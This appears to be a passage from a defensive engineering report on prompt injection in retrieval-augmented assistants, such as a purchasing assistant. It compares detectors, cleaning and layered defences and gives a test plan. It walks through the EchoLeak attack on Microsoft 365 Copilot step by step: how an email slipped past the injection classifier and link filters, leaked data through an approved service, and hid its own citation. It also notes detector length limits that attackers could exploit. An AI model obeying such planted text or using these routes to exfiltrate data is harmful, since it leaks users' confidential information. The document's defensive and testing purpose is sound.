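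Only items (b) and (c) can remain. The detector has a good chance of flagging this page because the raw version contains (a). A supplier who left out (a) would have a better chance of getting (b) through.

If a quarantined page is new, there is no approved copy to fall back on, so the buyer has neither the specifications nor the ordering address until someone reviews the page.

### When to run each check

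Most checks belong at ingestion, where the system runs them once per page and no buyer is waiting. Permissions and the list of approved sources can change after that, so the system checks them again at retrieval. It also has to scan the selected passages together then to catch an attack split across documents.

Stored text needs checking too. NVIDIA suggests periodically looking through the collection for outliers, entries whose vectors lie far from the others, and having a person review them. In a pump catalogue, this could reveal a passage about passwords, but (b) would not stand out because it is about pumps and suppliers.

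The detector scores the raw page because cleaning removes evidence that someone hid text, and the answering model gets only the cleaned version. The system therefore has to keep the original file so it can rescan the page later. The detector needs to score long pages in overlapping sections. Ghadamyari and Habibi cut off the detector's input at 8,000 characters. With that limit, a supplier could put (b) near the end of a long page, beyond the text the detector scores.

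**Rescanning.** Each stored score should include the version of the detector that produced it. If the company changes only the threshold, code can apply the new value to the stored scores. A new detector requires a new scan and a new threshold, because a cutoff of 0.5 may produce a very different false-positive rate than it did with the old detector. At Kev's 76 milliseconds per passage, one graphics processor can scan a million passages in about 21 hours. Pages that outsiders can edit should go first, and the old scores can stay in use until the new ones are ready.

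**Dropping or quarantining.** Dropping a page takes no staff time, but nobody finds out if the detector was wrong. A quarantined page waits for a person to release or reject it. If each of the forty suppliers has 500 pages and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the first scan produces 200 harmless pages to review. Staff can manage that many, but the same error rate on the open web would produce too many to review.

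A system can also refuse to answer. By default, llmshieldr leaves blocked passages out of the prompt and issues a warning, but its "escalate" setting is for applications that should stop instead. Stopping makes sense when the assistant is about to draft an order. For ordinary questions, stopping would let anyone who can plant a suspicious passage prevent an answer.

**Refilling.** If the system drops a passage, it should replace it with the next one in the ranking. Otherwise, a polluted set of results can leave the model with almost nothing to read. Screening 30 candidates to deliver ten takes three detector calls per passage delivered, but if the system stores scores at ingestion, it only has to look them up. The sample policy would stop after 100 candidates and tell the buyer if too few passed.

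**Passages without a score.** A detector can crash, time out or fail to read a file, leaving a passage without a score. Ghadamyari and Habibi's design lets such passages through. This is convenient in an experiment but risky in use, because an attacker can bypass the detector with a file that breaks it. The sample policy holds or drops unscored outside text. Since scanning happens at ingestion, a detector failure only delays new pages, and buyers can keep using those already approved.

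### How layers combine

Ghadamyari and Habibi's results can be used to check how much a second layer adds. With only a warning in the prompt as a defence, their 986 attack pages produced 275 successful attacks. Cleaning with citation prompting reduced this to 134 (49% of the original number), and the Kev gate alone reduced it to 166 (60%).

If the two layers failed independently, together they would leave 49% of 60%:

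27.9% × 0.49 × 0.60 ≈ 8.2%

The observed attack success rate was 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.3% to 7.2%. That is 56 successful attacks, compared with about 81 expected under independence.

Two layers can do better than this prediction when each tends to stop attacks that the other misses. Suppose 100 attacks would all succeed without a defence, half of them in hidden text and half in visible text. Cleaning stops the 50 hidden ones. Adding a detector that stops 40 attacks raises the total to 90 if all 40 are in visible text, but adds nothing if all 40 are in hidden text.

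| Attacks the detector stops | Attacks left after both layers |
|---|---|
| 40 visible | 10 |
| 20 hidden, 20 visible | 30, as independence predicts |
| 40 hidden | 50 |

If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of attacks that get past the first and second layers, the share that gets past both is *s*₁*s*₂ plus the covariance of the two failures. The covariance is negative when the layers tend to miss different attacks, as in the top row, and positive when they tend to miss the same ones, as in the bottom row.

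The zero-width attacks probably also contributed to the result. They rarely worked until cleaning restored their text, so the gate had almost none to prevent when used alone and many more when combined with cleaning.

Ghadamyari and Habibi also tested Laya, another decision model, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies (TF-IDF), but these detectors combined less well with the same cleaning. The predictions in this table come from the same multiplication.

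| Detector | ASR with detector alone | Predicted ASR with cleaning and citation prompting | Observed ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 16.8% | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 15.6% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| Laya | 13.3% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Kev performed worst of the three detectors when used alone but best in combination, so an operator who tested each detector only on its own would have chosen the wrong one. The word-frequency classifier may overlap with cleaning because look-alike letters defeat both. Laya also wrongly dropped 19.9% of the harmless pages that contained instructions, and using it reduced the share of ordinary answers that addressed the question from 85.6% to 73.7%.

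A second study supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is much weaker. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested three layers: screening the user's message, labelling and scanning the retrieved text, and checking the answer. With all three, the attack success rate fell from 71.4% to 11.3%, below the 17.3% predicted by multiplying their separate effects. But most of the test attacks came from users rather than documents, and the models were GPT-4o and two small models of similar age or older.

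Some of the study's conclusions also don't fit its numbers. Ahmed and colleagues claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones, but the layers' individual reductions in ASR add up to 79.6 percentage points, while all three together reduced it by 60.1. Adding the first layer to the other two lowered the false-positive rate from 7.4% to 4.8%, which is odd for a layer that can only block more. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that fewer attacks then reach the last layer, but a false-positive rate counts only harmless queries.

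Eight of the 32 attacks they found getting past all three layers were soft, implicit instructions in retrieved text. One type was an FAQ entry that ended with a bracketed remark suggesting a different style of answer. Item (b) is similar text.

These combined rates are averages over a particular mix of attacks, and an attacker doesn't have to use that mix. In the example with 100 attacks, the best pair of layers lets 10 through. If the attacker works out what those 10 have in common and sends only attacks like them, the success rate returns to 100%.

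The defences complemented each other less against Ghadamyari and Habibi's rewritten instructions. Across four sets of rewrites, including paraphrases and false claims of authority, the average ASR was 7.6% without defences, 2.9% with cleaning and citation prompting, 5.4% with the gate and 1.7% with all of them. The combined result is only slightly better than the 2.1% expected if the defences worked independently, though few of these attacks succeeded even without defences.

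### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a useful test of layered defences because it got through several of them in a widely used product. Researchers at Aim Security found the vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee one email, and when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, confidential data could leave the company without the employee clicking anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

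Ravia (2025), who heads the team that found EchoLeak, gives the fullest account of it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and describes how each defence failed.

| Stage | Defence in place | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves the email | No barrier between outside mail and internal files | Copilot searched both and put them in the same prompt |
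| A detector scans the email | Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions | The email seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Copilot writes a link containing the data | A filter that removed outside links from answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing links in Markdown |
| The answer contains an image | The same filter | It had the same gap for images, which browsers load without a click |
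| The browser requests the image | A Content Security Policy with approved image sources | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses on request |
| The employee reads the answer | References to the sources Copilot used | The email told its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

The attackers also had to get the email retrieved. The researchers wrote one long message with many sections, each presented as a guide to a different workplace topic, such as leave or onboarding. After chunking, each section could match different questions. A supplier could do the same with a long product page.

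Ravia calls the central failure an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The email contained a request for the most sensitive information in Copilot's context, which an outsider had no right to see. Information-flow control addresses this directly, because code could refuse to send an outside server any answer based on confidential files.

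Little has been published about Microsoft's fix. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on published information, dates the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything, and reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack. According to the case study, Microsoft also began removing the less common links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reportedly added options to keep outside communications out of some Copilot contexts.

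Removing links from incoming text doesn't stop the model from writing new ones. To close that last route, Microsoft also had to stop the Teams service from forwarding requests or remove it from the approved list. Neither account states which it did.

The sample policy would have blocked the leak at the image stage if the company's image server does not fetch outside addresses. An approved domain is safe only if every service on it is safe, and Copilot's list included whole families of Microsoft addresses. The policy would be less reliable at earlier stages, because its detector might have missed the email, as Microsoft's did, and its cleaning rules would not have changed the visible text.

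Reddy and Gujral compare eight possible defences in a table. They expect strict browser rules, lists of permitted addresses, a controlled image server and human review to stop the automatic leak, but expect labelling, source restrictions and output formatting rules to fail. They describe the marks in the table as results of their tests, but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the marks are judgements. In the text, they are more optimistic about source restrictions than in the table, arguing that EchoLeak fails if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. That seems right, because the email would then never be in the same prompt as the secrets.

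Copilot has had other flaws of this general type. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June, records one that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. The entry classes it as command injection, the same category as EchoLeak, but doesn't describe the attack.

### What Google, Microsoft and the standards bodies recommend

Google and Microsoft both assume that some injected instructions will get past their detectors. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* lists five layers around Gemini, in addition to training the model. Microsoft (2025) groups its measures by whether they prevent an injection, detect it or limit the damage.

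| Measure | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Classifiers for injected instructions | Prompt Shields |
| Marking | "Security thought reinforcement" | Spotlighting |
| Links and images | Markdown sanitiser and removal of suspicious addresses | Blocks on known ways of leaking data |
| Access to data | Not among the five layers | Permissions and sensitivity labels |
| Approval | User confirms certain actions | User consents to certain actions |
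| Alerts | Notifies the user | Alerts the customer's security team |

The Hacker News (2025) describes "security thought reinforcement" as inserting special markers into untrusted data, which is close to Microsoft's method. It also reports that Google's sanitiser stops external images from loading.

Microsoft also separates probabilistic defences from deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence, such as a detector or a marked prompt, makes an attack less likely to work. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails, whatever the model writes. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible and uses probabilistic ones to make attacks harder.

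EchoLeak shows how narrow such a guarantee can be. Copilot's link filter and browser policy were both deterministic, but the filter missed some ways of writing a link, and the policy approved a service that could reach any address. Blocking everything except a short list is safer than trying to name every dangerous format, because a deterministic rule can miss cases that nobody listed.

Extra layers have drawbacks that the sample policy shares. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guide for developers, mentions delays, false alarms and the work of maintaining and tuning each component. It also recommends privileges that expire after use. For example, the purchasing assistant could receive permission to send one email when the buyer approves it, instead of holding that permission all day.

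The standards bodies cover much of the same material in more general terms. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for all kinds of information systems. Reddy and Gujral match OWASP's older 2023 list and the NIST controls to the stages of EchoLeak. The last column adds the corresponding rule from the sample policy.

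| Failure in EchoLeak | OWASP risk (2023) | NIST control | Rule in the sample policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector missed the email | Prompt injection | Input validation; monitoring | Detector and quarantine |
| Copilot combined outside mail with internal data | Excessive agency | Least privilege | Source classes and labels |
| Filter missed the link | Insecure output handling | Information-flow enforcement; boundary protection | Only approved links |
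| Approved service forwarded the data | Insecure output handling; sensitive information disclosure | Boundary protection | Company image server only |
| Answer didn't mention the email | Overreliance | Audit records and their review | Log of every passage used |

Reddy and Gujral did the matching themselves, so neither body has endorsed it. It still suggests that established controls apply to RAG systems, and it draws attention to logging, which is easy to neglect. If a model leaves a source out of its references, only a log written by ordinary code can show that the source was in the prompt.

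But a company could have every control in the table and still be vulnerable. Copilot had input validation, an output filter and a boundary, and each had a gap. Ravia argues the categories are too broad to guide a defence, and compares them with "buffer overflow", a general term for a family of programming errors. Engineers developed a specific protection once they identified stack overflows as a distinct type. He hopes naming scope violations will have a similar effect, although his company also sells a product that it claims stops them.

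### A test plan

The company needs to test the whole assistant as well as the detector. Rai, for instance, reports a 0.6% attack success rate for a small detector, but this is the share of attacks the detector failed to flag. Some of those attacks would have failed against the answering model anyway, and the figure doesn't include the effects of cleaning and labels.

| What to measure | Test material | Example of a target |
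|---|---|---|
| ASR by carrier | 300 pairs of pages per carrier, with and without a planted instruction | Under 1% for every hidden carrier |
| FPR on harmless instructions | 1,000 of the company's own order forms, manuals and safety notices | At most 1% |
| Answer quality | 1,000 ordinary questions with known answers | No more than 3 points lost |
| Latency | Normal traffic, including the busiest hour | At most 0.2 seconds added in 95% of cases |
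| Adaptive attacks | Several hundred attempts per case | No unapproved action and no data leak |

Attack success rate (ASR) should be reported separately for each carrier, including visible text, look-alike letters, zero-width characters and table cells as well as hidden HTML, because a single average would hide a carrier that always works. If no attack succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A hundred attempts without a success therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300.

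Testers can plant an instruction that asks for a harmless marker word, then use software to search for the word in the answer. They should read a sample of the apparent successes, because a model may quote the marker while refusing to follow the instruction. Ghadamyari and Habibi used a language model to check their apparent successes, and it classified between 93.5% and 95.5% as genuine.

A marker doesn't work for (b) or (c), which are meant to change an opinion. The tester can instead ask the same questions with and without the item on the page and compare how often the assistant recommends the supplier. If the share rises from 30% to 45%, the item has changed the recommendation in at least 15% of cases, even if no answer looks suspicious.

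**False positives.** It helps to test a detector on the same sentence in a harmless document and in an attack, as Rai did, because a detector that catches many attacks can also flag many harmless documents. In Rai's main test, the first Prompt Guard caught 90% of attacks but also flagged 69% of harmless texts.

**Answer quality.** Some of the test questions should depend on a table, a hidden tab or a single supplier's page. A wrong answer can still address the question, so Ghadamyari and Habibi also compared answers with the top-voted human reply. Adding the gate raised agreement by 1.3 percentage points (interval −0.9 to +3.6). That precision required 1,000 questions, so a company that can write only 100 shouldn't expect to detect a loss of a few points.

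Latency tests should match the way the system will run. Rai's detector took between 293 and 404 milliseconds for a single passage, but averaged 37 milliseconds per passage when it processed many at once. The batch figure applies to a nightly scan, and the single-passage figure to a buyer waiting for an answer. Ahmed and colleagues measured a median delay of 61 milliseconds for their three layers, but they ran one request at a time on dedicated hardware and expect heavier traffic to increase the slowest times.

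A tester running adaptive attacks should know the policy, see the detector's scores and have at least several hundred attempts per case, because some attacks in earlier studies needed dozens. The tester can start from published attacks. Microsoft has released more than 370,000 prompts from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which over 800 people tried to get past its defences.

Data leaks need their own test. The tester puts an invented secret in a file the assistant can read, tries to make the assistant send it to an outside server, and checks that server's log for the secret. The attempts should cover every way of writing a link or image that the chat window can display, and every service on the approved list that can fetch another address.

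Test results go out of date when anything in the system changes. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find new weaknesses. A smaller company can save every attack that has worked and rerun them all whenever it changes the model, parser, detector or prompt. Reddy and Gujral recommend treating each new data source as a new route for attacks, so adding supplier tickets to the corpus would require another round of adaptive tests before buyers can search them.
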